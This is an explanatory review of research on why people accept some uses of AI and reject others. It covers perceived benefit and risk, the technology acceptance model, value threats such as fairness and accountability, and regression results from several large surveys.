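# Why people accept some uses of AI and reject others: perceived benefits and threats to human values

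## What acceptance means and the theories behind it

Research on the public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) examines which uses people welcome, which they refuse, and why. Its methods come mostly from the psychology of risk, opinion polling and older studies of how office workers took up computers. US adults see both risks and benefits in AI, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026). Opinions also depend heavily on the use. An office worker may welcome a program that drafts email but object to one that sets criminal sentences, even if the same language model runs both.

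Higher stakes in court, and so greater risk, may be the only reason one person judges similar software so differently. But sentencing also involves things that people value apart from risk, such as equal treatment and a judge who has to answer for the decision. If only risk matters, people should come to accept a sufficiently accurate sentencing program. If these values count separately, some of the opposition may remain however accurate the program becomes.

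Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that support for AI varies strongly by field. People tend to favour AI that seems to extend human ability, as in medical diagnostics, and to distrust AI that seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. To explain this pattern, we need to know what the people in those studies were accepting or refusing.

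### Four kinds of acceptance

Surveys use the word "acceptance" for at least four things: willingness to use a system; willingness to be subject to its decisions, as a job applicant or a defendant is, usually without using the software; support for its use by others, such as a hospital or the police; and the judgement that its use is morally all right. Acceptance in the broad sense covers the first three, while the moral judgement is called acceptability. A person can have one without the other. A student may rely on a chatbot for essays while thinking it wrong, and someone with no interest in an AI companion may see nothing wrong with one.

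The Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Finds Most People Trust Doctors More than AI* (2025) reports, from two nationally representative surveys, that most people are reluctant to let ChatGPT and other AI tools diagnose their own condition but see promise in technologies that use AI to help diagnose cancer. A respondent with both opinions rejects diagnosis by a chatbot but supports AI as a tool in cancer medicine. The two questions also differ in other ways. A general chatbot is not a specialised diagnostic tool, and a tool that "helps" presumably leaves a doctor in charge. These differences are reason enough not to report a single figure for the acceptance of medical AI.

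Biały and colleagues found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. They themselves use "acceptance" only for willingness to use AI, which excludes the defendant. The word "trust" appeared on average more than a hundred times per paper in their collection, although only about a tenth of the papers specifically studied it.

People's answers also depend on how general the question is. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 study by Theo Araujo and colleagues in which people had mixed opinions about how fair and useful automated decisions are for society. When asked about specific decisions, people rated AI's decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher.

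### Benefit and risk as people perceive them

The oldest theory in this area concerns technology in general. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much danger a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits. He measured danger by accidental deaths and looked for the answer in historical data, assuming that society had already found acceptable balances by trial and error. He also separated "voluntary" activities from "involuntary" ones. People choose whether to ski, but a family living beside a power station has much less say over its risk. Similarly, the email program is a voluntary risk and the sentencing program an imposed one, so comparing only their error rates would miss this difference.

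Starr's method relies on what people have tolerated in the past, which may not be what they would have agreed to, and Starr conceded that authorities and dogma can influence public acceptance. The alternative is to ask people. In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's work, Otway and Cohen (1975) named psychometric surveys, which measure judgements on numerical scales, as a way to determine what risks a society will accept. Three years later, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues carried out the study that most later work builds on.

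Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated that study almost unchanged with a varied group of US residents. Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some ranked them by benefit to society, ignoring the risks, then gave the least beneficial a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as beneficial. Others did the same for the risk of dying. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to become. Finally, they rated the character of each risk on nine scales, including whether people take it on voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how much gut-level dread it arouses.

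Respondents gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. Perceived risk therefore differs from measured danger. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had traced the difference to two dimensions. "Dread risk" rises when consequences seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening, and "unknown risk" rises when a hazard seems new, delayed in its effects or poorly understood. Almost 40 years later, Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two dimensions, but dread had become more influential and depended more on whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable. People have similar complaints about AI when they say that a machine has taken a decision out of their hands.

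Elke Weber, one of the two authors, had earlier helped to put the trade-off between benefit and risk into a simple formula:

willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

Here *b* stands for how heavily a person weighs risk. Suppose two people both rate an AI system 6 for benefit and 4 for risk. If *b* is 1 for the first person, the result is 6 − (1 × 4) = +2. If *b* is 2 for the second, it is 6 − (2 × 4) = −2. The first person would accept the system and the second would reject it, even though they gave it the same ratings.

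### Why risk and benefit move in opposite directions

The formula treats benefit and risk as separate judgements. Actual benefits and risks tend, if anything, to rise together, because society usually bans or abandons things that are dangerous and of little use. But Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* that people who judge a technology high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and that this is linked to their overall evaluation of it. People who like a technology see more benefit and less risk in it than people who dislike it.

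The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people base specific judgements on their general feeling about a thing. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested it in two ways. The first test assumed that people in a hurry should rely more on feeling. The researchers asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items for risk and benefit, and gave about half of the students a time limit of 5.2 seconds. For each item, they then calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings, which can range from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 to +1. The correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

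In their other experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. A paragraph on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though it didn't mention benefits. The texts changed the judgement they were aimed at in only half of all trials, and in 45% of those the other judgement moved as the theory predicts.

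Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with a larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and again found a strong inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The one exception was that reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling connects the two judgements, since people might infer one from the other. The evidence for the inverse relation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the affect heuristic as its explanation. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, added nine contemporary hazards to the old list, including some connected with fake news, and found a very strong inverse relation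 among 382 participants who each rated both risk and benefit.

A person who calls AI sentencing both dangerous and useless may have judged its risks and its usefulness separately, or may dislike the idea and let that dislike shape both ratings. Psychologists call the second case a halo effect. Researchers cannot easily tell the two apart when a questionnaire collects all the ratings at one sitting.

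### The technology acceptance model

A separate line of research began with office software, which employers bought but staff did not always use. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, proposed that whether people use a system depends largely on whether they believe it will improve their performance and take little effort to use. In two studies with 152 users and four programs, perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with people's reports of their current use and 0.85 with their predictions of future use. Perceived ease of use had correlations of 0.45 and 0.59. Davis suggested that ease of use may increase use mainly by making a program seem more useful.

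*Technology Acceptance Model*, a review by Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), describes how a system's features shape the two beliefs at the core of the model. These beliefs form an attitude or intention, which leads to use. Later versions of the model added social influences, such as what colleagues think, and feelings, such as anxiety about computers.

The model suits the email program well but the sentencing program badly, since the defendant does not use the sentencing program and gains nothing from a convenient screen. A judge might find it useful and easy to use, and so "accept" it in Davis's sense, while the defendant and much of the public object. The model leaves out the person the program is used on, as well as the objection that a use is wrong however well it works.

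### Threats to values

The public tends to express that objection in terms of autonomy, fairness or accountability, words that specialists define more narrowly. In everyday speech, autonomy means having a real say over what happens to you. A driver feels a loss of autonomy when the car corrects the steering and there is no way to turn the correction off. Fairness means that similar cases are treated alike and that nobody suffers for belonging to the wrong group. Two applicants with the same qualifications, for example, expect the same chance of an interview. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) cites Amazon's résumé-screening tool, since retired, which put women at a disadvantage. Accountability means that somebody has to explain a decision, answer for it and put it right. It is missing when a tenant receives a wrong electricity bill and can reach only staff who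 blame "the system".

A value threat is the perception that a use of AI damages something of this kind. Benefits can outweigh many value threats. The driver may give up some control for a large enough gain in safety, and the lost control is then another item to subtract in the formula above.

A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for any amount of benefit, whereas a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh any ordinary drawback. Someone who objects to AI sentencing because of its errors should object less as the errors disappear, but someone who believes that only a human being may take away another's freedom would still object. Researchers can look for protected values by asking whether a person would still object if the risks were tiny and the benefits huge. Those who say yes show what researchers call consequence insensitivity, which is common among opponents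 of genetically modified food. Strong feeling doesn't prove that a value is protected, since people can be furious about a drawback and still accept it for a large enough benefit.

### How researchers measure these judgements

Researchers often use regression, which estimates an outcome from several measures at once, to find out how much each concern matters. A regression coefficient is the change in the estimated outcome when one measure rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Brauner and colleagues analysed ratings of 71 statements about AI. In their regression of overall evaluation, the coefficients were +0.710 for perceived benefit and −0.504 for perceived risk. This means that a statement rated one unit higher in benefit scored about 0.7 units better overall than another of equal risk.

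Explained variance, or R², is the share of the differences in an outcome that a model accounts for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so Davis's correlation of 0.63 between usefulness and current use means that usefulness accounted for about 40% of the differences in use. The 0.85 for future use would give 72%, but that correlation is between two opinions the same person gave about the same program, and some of the agreement may come from a wish to be consistent. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) followed users for 14 weeks and found that usefulness explained more than half of the variance in their intentions.

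A high R² can also come from averaging. Among the students in the Australian experiment who were not rushed, with two extreme items left out, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.62 when Finucane and colleagues used the group's average rating for each item. When calculated for each student separately, it averaged −0.33. These correlations correspond to 38% and roughly 11% of variance explained. Averaging cancels out disagreements between individuals, so a model may describe very well how the public ranks uses of AI but predict any one person's views poorly.

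Many researchers prefer experiments because regression on survey answers cannot show what causes what. In a vignette experiment, people judge short descriptions whose details the researchers vary at random. The nuclear power texts are an example. Because people were assigned a text at random, the difference in ratings must come from the text. A conjoint experiment varies several features together and asks people to choose. They might compare two systems for handling welfare claims that differ in error rate, speed and whether an official checks each decision. If adding the official attracts as many choices as halving the errors, participants value the two changes about equally. The method is good at measuring how much people would give up for a value, but less good at detecting values they would refuse to trade, because a participant who objects to both systems usually has to pick one anyway.

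## Convenience, efficiency and who gains from them

Most people expect AI to save time and trouble, and those who expect more from it are more willing to accept it. But an organisation that uses AI to judge people may get the savings while those people are no better off. Acceptance therefore also depends on what kind of gain people see and who they think gets it.

### What people count as a benefit

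*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Each person answered questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. The survey asked how far people expected each of twelve possible benefits and whether they had experienced or observed it.

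Overall, 83% expected at least moderate benefits and 73% had already experienced some. More than three quarters had seen AI improve efficiency, cut the time spent on repetitive tasks, or make information and services easier to reach. Increased fairness was the least common benefit, at 54%.

Using AI to make a process faster, cheaper and less tedious doesn't guarantee that the person affected gets a correct diagnosis or a fair decision. A welfare office that uses AI to answer claims in a day rather than a month gives every applicant a faster answer, including those it wrongly turns down.

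The two kinds of gain also vary by country. In emerging economies, 84% had seen AI improve outcomes for people and 66% had seen it increase fairness, compared with 64% and 43% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may fill gaps in poorer countries, for example where doctors are scarce. A patient there may get care they otherwise couldn't get, while a patient in a rich country may only get the same care sooner.

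Even the efficiency gains are less certain than people expect. Among employees whose organisations use AI, 67% said it had made work more efficient. But 39% said it had increased the time spent on repetitive or mundane tasks, slightly more than the 36% who said it had reduced that time.

### How strongly benefit predicts acceptance

Perceived benefit predicts acceptance of AI less closely than usefulness predicted people's expected use of office software in Davis's studies. Gillespie and colleagues asked people how far they accept or approve of the use of AI. The correlation between this acceptance and expected and experienced benefits ranged from 0.41 to 0.63, so perceived benefit alone accounts for 17% to 40% of the differences in acceptance. The correlation with actual use was about 0.4.

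People who expect a lot from AI also tend to trust it, which makes it hard to tell what benefit contributes by itself. The researchers therefore fitted a model in which beliefs about AI affect acceptance both directly and by way of trust. Perceived benefit had a coefficient of 0.22 on acceptance and 0.23 on trust, and trust had a coefficient of 0.43 on acceptance. Adding the direct and indirect routes gives:

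0.22 + (0.23 × 0.43) ≈ 0.32

The same sum gives about −0.08 for perceived risk and 0.44 for institutional factors, meaning the belief that current laws are adequate and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. On these figures, perceived benefit counts almost four times as much as perceived risk, but less than institutional factors.

The figure for risk is probably too low, because the measure of trust includes whether people think AI is safe and secure to use, and the model may count some of their fear as lack of trust. A halo effect may inflate the links between benefit, trust and acceptance. Gillespie and colleagues also warn against inferring causes from their survey.

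Across all countries, 42% said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks for them personally, 32% said the risks outweigh the benefits, and 26% said the two are balanced. The share who said the benefits outweigh the risks ranged from 30% in Australia to 74% in Nigeria. The table shows Gillespie and colleagues' results for nine countries, with average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| Country | Expected benefit | Concern about risk | Acceptance | Say benefits outweigh risks |
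|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 55% |
| Egypt | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 61% |
| Colombia | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 39% |
| China | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 69% |
| France | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 33% |
| Germany | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 37% |
| Japan | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 41% |
| Australia | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 30% |
| Finland | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 32% |

Acceptance of AI mostly tracks the benefits people expect. People in emerging and advanced economies are about equally worried about AI's risks (78% and 79% are at least moderately concerned), but 90% of people in emerging economies expect benefits, compared with 79% in advanced ones. The online samples in emerging economies overrepresented university graduates, but the pattern held after adjusting for age and education.

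Colombia is an exception. Colombians expect slightly more benefit from AI than the Chinese do but accept it less, and far fewer of them think the benefits outweigh the risks. They worry more about the risks and have less confidence in their country's safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show which of these lowers acceptance.

Gillespie and colleagues report that 65% of Australians expect a range of benefits from AI, more than twice the share who think these benefits outweigh the risks. People who see more benefit in AI are more likely to support its use, but perceived benefit does not predict their views on how AI should be governed.

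### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

These surveys cover attitudes to AI on its own, but people often have to choose between an AI and a human. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 136 studies that compared the two, most of them experiments. The studies provided 287 effect sizes, or measured differences, from 119,358 participants. Acceptance here covers both favourable attitudes towards an AI and decisions to use it. The measure is Cohen's *d*, the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the typical spread of the responses. A value of zero means that people respond equally well to both on average.

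The average was −0.15, a slight preference for the human over the AI, which researchers call AI aversion. A randomly chosen response to an AI would be better than a randomly chosen response to a human about 46% of the time. But individual results ranged from −2.04 to +1.53, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

To explain the spread, Li and colleagues distinguish two ways of seeing AI. People who see it as a tool weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, much as in Davis's model. People who see it as an agent that decides and acts by itself judge it more as they would a person, and care about trust and control.

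The view of AI as a tool and the view of it as an agent both predict that people will prefer a more capable AI, but their other predictions differ. A price should put people off a tool, but might suggest that an agent has expertise. Having to take part in the work makes a tool less convenient, but may give people a welcome sense of control over an agent. People should also prefer a tool that can do many things, but an agent that specialises.

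Perceived capability had the largest positive effect. In studies where people saw the AI as better than humans at the task, *d* was 0.475 higher, other things being equal. It was also 0.278 higher for general-purpose AI than for specialist AI, as the tool view predicts. But *d* was 0.335 lower for AI that carried out decisions than for AI that only gave advice, which fits the concern with control in the agent view. User involvement made no measurable difference.

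These results do not show whether people see AI as a tool or as an agent. Li and colleagues assigned features to the two views themselves, and they call for research that directly tests how each view affects acceptance. The effect of capability is also less certain than its size suggests. Only 21 of the 287 effect sizes involved an AI that people perceived as better than humans, and those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

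Still, the figures give a rough idea of how much an AI's capability can offset. If the effects simply add up, which they may not do in practice, an AI that outperforms humans and acts by itself is slightly more acceptable than an ordinary AI that only advises (0.475 − 0.335 = +0.14). If its task also involves moral judgement (−0.204) and sensitive personal data (−0.228), the total falls to −0.29, making the more capable AI the less acceptable of the two.

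### Who receives the benefit

The benefits of AI may go to the user, to an organisation or to society. A patient benefits personally from using AI to understand a test result. An employer gains when AI sorts job applications faster, and society gains when it shortens queues in the courts. One system can provide all three kinds of benefit, but the person subject to its decisions may get none of them.

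In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42% in human resources. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues think this reflects the direct benefit of more precise diagnosis and treatment, along with people's trust in doctors. In hiring, much of the saving goes to the employer, while the decision affects the applicant. That may help explain the gap, but the survey can't prove it because the two uses differ in many other ways. The survey also measured willingness to trust AI, which is not the same as accepting its use.

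Biały and colleagues' review found that attitudes differ between settings people associate with care, such as healthcare and education, and settings they associate with control, such as policing. AI in healthcare and education is meant to benefit patients and pupils, while AI surveillance is usually not meant to benefit the people being watched.

Some evidence suggests that people don't mind AI use more when others bear the consequences. Li and colleagues found no significant difference (−0.061) between tasks that affect only the user and tasks that also affect other people. The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate penalty is still possible. The comparison also combines tasks that help other people with tasks that harm them, so it doesn't directly test whether it matters who gains.

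Employers and employees share the gains from AI at work unevenly, since an employer can benefit from a system that gives staff more work and closer supervision. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 46% of employees said that AI had increased revenue-generating activity, and 42% said that it had increased the monitoring of staff. While 40% said that AI had reduced their workload, 26% said that it had increased it.

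Employees can also shift the risks of using AI to their employer. Almost half (48%) had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to public AI tools, and 66% had at some time relied on AI output without evaluating it. An employee who finishes early this way keeps the time saved, while the company and its customers bear the risk of a leak or a mistake.

People with high incomes were also more likely to have experienced or observed benefits from AI (80%, compared with 60% of people with low incomes). The two groups were about equally concerned about harm.

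### A tenant, a landlord and an AI

Law is a useful test because AI could save money for the parties and time for the courts, while the losing party bears the harm of a bad outcome. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 German adults in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story about a tenant whose shower goes cold and whose water then turns brown. She drafts a complaint with generative AI, saving the cost of a lawyer, and her landlord also consults an AI. At court, an AI tool on a tablet helps them agree on a month's free rent.

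Participants described in their own words the risks and benefits of two uses of AI: legal consultation, in which it informs people about their rights and helps with documents, and legal mediation, in which it helps settle disputes. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, and explained their rating.

For consultation, people most often named help with procedure, such as drafting letters and getting an overview of the options. Saving time and money came next, and about 10% mentioned relief for overworked legal professionals. For mediation, they most often named saving time, followed by saving money. Some people hoped for more neutral decisions, but this was a secondary benefit in both uses. People therefore mostly expected gains in process, which the story may have encouraged by describing an AI that drafts a complaint and saves a legal fee.

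The risks were more varied than the benefits. For consultation, the researchers counted 17 kinds of risk and 8 kinds of benefit. AI errors were the most common worry for both consultation and mediation. For consultation, gaps in the AI's data or legal knowledge came second and the lack of a human element, such as empathy, came third. For mediation, the lack of a human element came second.

Despite the longer list of risks, people leaned slightly towards the benefits. The average rating was 3.29 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation, just above the midpoint of 3. Mediation rated about the same even though it is closer to a judge's work and the European Union's AI Act treats it as high-risk, perhaps because the tenant and landlord in the story could have refused the settlement and the stakes were low. The result therefore doesn't show how people would rate an AI that imposed a sentence or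 an eviction.

People who thought that AI generally gives fair, unbiased and trustworthy recommendations were more likely to say that the benefits outweigh the risks. How often they used generative AI made no significant difference. Neither did their opinion of the German legal system, so there was no evidence that dissatisfaction with the courts drives people towards AI. The predictors together explained only about 11% of the differences in ratings.

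### What people give up for convenience

In their explanations, some participants in the legal study were willing to give up some accuracy or personal attention for a service that is cheaper and easier to reach. One thought that proper legal advice was probably more accurate, but would use AI to get some basic knowledge first. Another argued that AI gives people who can't afford a lawyer access to the law. Several accepted AI for simple cases like the rental dispute, or if a human checked its work.

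Others opposed letting AI decide cases. One welcomed its help in settling out of court but insisted that a judge must decide in court proceedings. Another objected that AI forces cases into patterns and misses what is particular to each, and concluded: "Cost and time savings do not outweigh this disadvantage." Still others said that AI would never match human communication in resolving a conflict.

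Kieslich and colleagues did not vary the size of the savings, so it is unclear whether larger savings would have changed these refusals. A tenant who rejects AI that would save a few weeks might accept it if it saved two years. The objection that AI overlooks the details of a case might also fade if AI became good at noticing them.

Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra rewards for performance or accuracy, which suggests that people rely on AI more readily when a good result pays them personally. In other research, support rises when people hear that an AI is better and cheaper than a human. The evidence on charging for AI is much weaker, because only 8 of the 287 effect sizes involved a cost and a few of them drive the result. Acceptance was 0.368 higher when using the AI cost something, the opposite of what a simple preference for savings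 would predict, but little can be concluded from this about what people would pay.

None of this shows how much convenience people would give up to have a human decide, such as how many months a litigant would wait for a judge. A conjoint experiment could estimate this by asking people to choose between, say, an AI decision next week and a judge's decision in six months, while varying the delay, the fee and the error rate. It would also need to let people reject both options, or it would miss those who refuse any such trade-off.

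## How benefit, risk and moral concerns combine into a verdict

A tenant may like the low price of AI legal advice, worry about its mistakes and feel that a machine does not belong in a courtroom, yet still form one overall opinion of it. Two studies use formulas to describe how the public combines such judgments. A German study includes only perceived risk and perceived benefit. An American one adds three moral concerns: that a use of AI is dishonest, that it is unnatural, and that it reduces accountability. Both formulas fit average opinion closely, but they differ on whether risk and benefit are enough to explain it.

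### A formula with only risk and benefit

Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, matched to the population in age, gender and education. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or be in ten years, such as "promotes innovation" and "determines warfare". Each person saw a random 15 and rated on six-point scales how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%, or −1 to +1.

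They then averaged the ratings of each scenario, about 230 per scenario, and used regression to estimate the average overall evaluation from average risk and benefit:

overall evaluation = 0.012 − (0.490 × risk) + (0.672 × benefit) + (0.138 × risk × benefit)

This formula accounts for 96.5% of the differences between the 71 scenarios. Its coefficients, −0.490 for risk and +0.672 for benefit, appear in both the article that Brauner and colleagues published in 2025 and the regression table of the 2024 preprint. The preprint's abstract gives −0.504 and +0.710, probably from a version of the formula without the last term, since dropping that term would shift both coefficients towards those figures.

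For the scenario in which AI carries out medical diagnoses, the average ratings were 0.209 for risk and 0.323 for benefit, the highest benefit of all 71. The formula gives:

0.012 − (0.490 × 0.209) + (0.672 × 0.323) + (0.138 × 0.209 × 0.323) ≈ +0.14

The actual overall rating was +0.16. For the scenario in which AI "administers justice in legal matters", risk was 0.646 and benefit −0.260, meaning that people found it more useless than useful:

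0.012 − (0.490 × 0.646) + (0.672 × −0.260) + (0.138 × 0.646 × −0.260) ≈ −0.50

People actually rated AI judges at −0.43, slightly more favourably than the formula's figure. If they objected to AI judges morally as well as thinking them risky and useless, we would expect the rating to fall below that figure. The ratings also leave little room for a separate moral objection in other scenarios that people might reject on principle. AI deciding about our death, determining warfare, making political decisions and supervising our private life all scored within 0.05 of the formula's figures. One of the formula's largest errors is for "is misused by criminals", which people rated at −0.66 when the formula gives −0.53.

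Benefit has a larger coefficient than risk. Benefit alone accounts for about 82% of the differences between scenarios, and risk alone for 64%. These shares overlap, adding up to more than 100%, because scenarios that seem riskier also tend to seem less useful (a correlation of −0.52). Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found in *Misalignments in AI Perception* that the public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit, while experts give it about a third as much.

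Although benefit had the larger coefficient, people rated the scenarios negatively overall, at −0.20 on average. Their average ratings were 0.35 for risk and −0.05 for benefit. Only 16 of the 71 scenarios had a positive overall rating, and only three seemed safe to people: AI being humorous, AI creating valuable art and AI keeping elderly people company. At its current risk rating, AI justice would need a benefit rating of about 0.4 for a neutral overall rating, and no scenario's benefit rating was that high.

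The last term in the formula is an interaction, which lets the weight of benefit depend on the level of risk. A negative interaction would mean that benefit counts for less as risk rises, as we might expect if people stop accepting risk in return for benefit once a use seems dangerous enough. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant, so there is no sign of such a cut-off. But the test is weak because hardly any scenario combined high risk with high benefit, and the estimate is consistent with anything from a slightly negative interaction to a clearly positive one.

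The perceived likelihood of a scenario made no significant difference to how people rated it. They thought self-driving cars and criminal misuse of AI were almost equally likely (0.689 and 0.677), but rated self-driving cars at +0.04 overall and criminal misuse at −0.66. People who expect a development therefore do not necessarily favour it, or even feel resigned to it.

### Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability

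Unlike the German questionnaire, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked about moral concerns directly. The study covered 100 applications of AI, and each of its 589 participants in the United States was asked about 12 of them. Participants rated how acceptable each application was from 1 to 7 and judged, yes or no, whether it was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural and whether it reduced accountability. A risk score of 0.91 therefore means that 91% of those asked called the application risky.

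Eriksson and colleagues narrowed twelve candidate concerns to these five using a pilot study in which 120 people judged 88 applications. For the main study, they removed applications that would raise the same moral concern without AI, such as general deception, and wrote new ones to fill gaps.

Autonomy and fairness are not among the final five concerns, but people may still care about both. A concern adds little to a formula if it rises and falls with another concern already included, and the accountability question may have picked up some of the worry about fairness. The applications that people most often said reduce accountability included deciding asylum cases (72%), hiring without human review (68%), and judging small claims and grading students' work (67% each). In each of these, one person may be treated worse than another. Worry about autonomy may show up in the same answers, since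 63% also said that letting AI decide how you vote reduces accountability. A formula with five concerns can therefore predict verdicts well without including everything that people object to.

Average acceptability ranged from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. Risk and benefit alone explain 69.6% of the variance in acceptability. Adding the three moral concerns raises this to 91.4%, accounting for almost three quarters of the variance that risk and benefit leave unexplained. With 100 applications, we would expect adding any three measures to raise R² by only about one percentage point by chance, compared with the 22 points here.

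The researchers also fitted separate formulas to 40 personal uses, such as following AI advice about a relationship, and 40 organisational uses, such as using AI to decide who gets government benefits. Each formula starts with the value in the first row, then adds each coefficient multiplied by the share of people who saw that quality in the application.

| | Personal uses | Organisational uses |
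|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.90 | 5.92 |
| Risk | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
| Dishonesty | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| Reduced accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |
| Variance explained | 94.4% | 96.9% |

Benefit is the strongest predictor for personal uses, while dishonesty and unnaturalness have the largest coefficients for organisational ones. An organisational use that everybody calls unnatural scores 2.62 points lower than an otherwise similar one that nobody calls unnatural. Benefit is not significant for organisational uses, but this doesn't prove that people ignore it there. Benefit and unnaturalness have a correlation of −0.62 across all 100 applications, so it is hard to tell their effects apart with only 40 cases.

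One of the organisational uses is letting AI determine criminal sentences without human review. Of those asked, 91% called it risky, 20% beneficial, 39% dishonest and 50% unnatural, and 62% said it reduces accountability:

5.92 − (1.64 × 0.91) + (1.05 × 0.20) − (2.27 × 0.39) − (2.62 × 0.50) − (0.99 × 0.62) ≈ 1.83

The actual rating was 1.85. For office tasks such as drafting emails, the same method gives 5.74, close to the actual rating of 5.88. The formula therefore puts AI sentencing about 3.9 points below the email program. Sentencing loses 1.25 points because more people think it risky and 0.59 because fewer think it beneficial. It loses another 1.10 for unnaturalness, 0.70 for dishonesty and 0.28 for reduced accountability. Risk and benefit make up slightly less than half of the gap. If the formula describes how people judge, making AI sentencing as safe and useful as an email program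 would still leave it about two points less acceptable.

Among personal uses, the clearest example is having a romantic relationship with an AI robot. Only 42% called this risky, but 97% called it unnatural. Another 11% called it beneficial and 26% dishonest, and 12% said it reduces accountability:

3.90 − (1.04 × 0.42) + (2.72 × 0.11) − (1.16 × 0.26) − (1.59 × 0.97) − (0.11 × 0.12) ≈ 1.91

The actual rating was 1.89. Letting AI drive a car with nobody on board was much more acceptable, at 3.43, even though 94% of people called it risky. More people saw a benefit in the driverless car (35%), but the largest part of the difference in the formula comes from unnaturalness, which only 28% saw in the car.

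The last 20 applications were about how people treat AI. Deceiving an AI about its intended use scored 2.44, while shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing scored 5.24. The formula for these 20 cases predicts the deception score closely, at 2.26, but gives only 4.26 for the shutdown. People were about one point more willing to accept the shutdown than predicted from their answers about the five qualities. Eriksson and colleagues interpret this acceptance as a belief that people have a right to control AI, which is not among the five qualities.

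### Why risk and benefit suffice in one study but not the other

Perceived risk and benefit account for 96.5% of the differences in verdicts in the German study and 69.6% in the US study. National culture may explain part of this gap, but the two studies also asked about different things.

Most of the German scenarios describe a state of the world or something AI does, such as "AI improves our health" or "AI destroys many jobs". Nobody in these scenarios decides to use AI, so there is nobody to call dishonest or irresponsible. Many also state a good or bad result. If AI improves our health, it is useful by definition, and a person who calls it useful is unlikely to rate it as negative. The American applications mostly describe a person or organisation choosing to use AI in a certain way, such as a company that lets it hire people without review, or a man who tells his girlfriend that he is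 leaving because an AI recommended it. Participants judge that choice without being told how it turns out.

Using AI to improve one's dating profile scored 3.23, below the middle of the scale, although only 19% called it risky and 48% called it beneficial. Risk and benefit alone would suggest a fairly good score, but 84% called it dishonest. The scenario might well score better if it were worded as "AI makes people look more attractive online", because that wording hides the person who misleads others.

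The studies also measured different verdicts. Brauner and colleagues asked whether a scenario was positive or negative, which is close to asking whether it is useful or useless. Eriksson and colleagues asked whether a use was acceptable, which is a moral question. Someone can see it as positive overall that AI writes better love letters than people do and still find it unacceptable to send a letter written by AI.

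Participants in the German study may also have understood risk more broadly. Brauner and colleagues asked about harm to society, but left the answers out of the analysis because their correlation with personal risk was 0.93. Participants who rated AI justice as "high-risk" for themselves may have been thinking of unfair trials as well as errors in their own case. If so, the risk term in the two-term formula also captures moral concerns, and the formula's high R² does not show that those concerns are unimportant. The American study separates risk from moral concerns better, because participants were asked about each one and their answers diverged for some uses.

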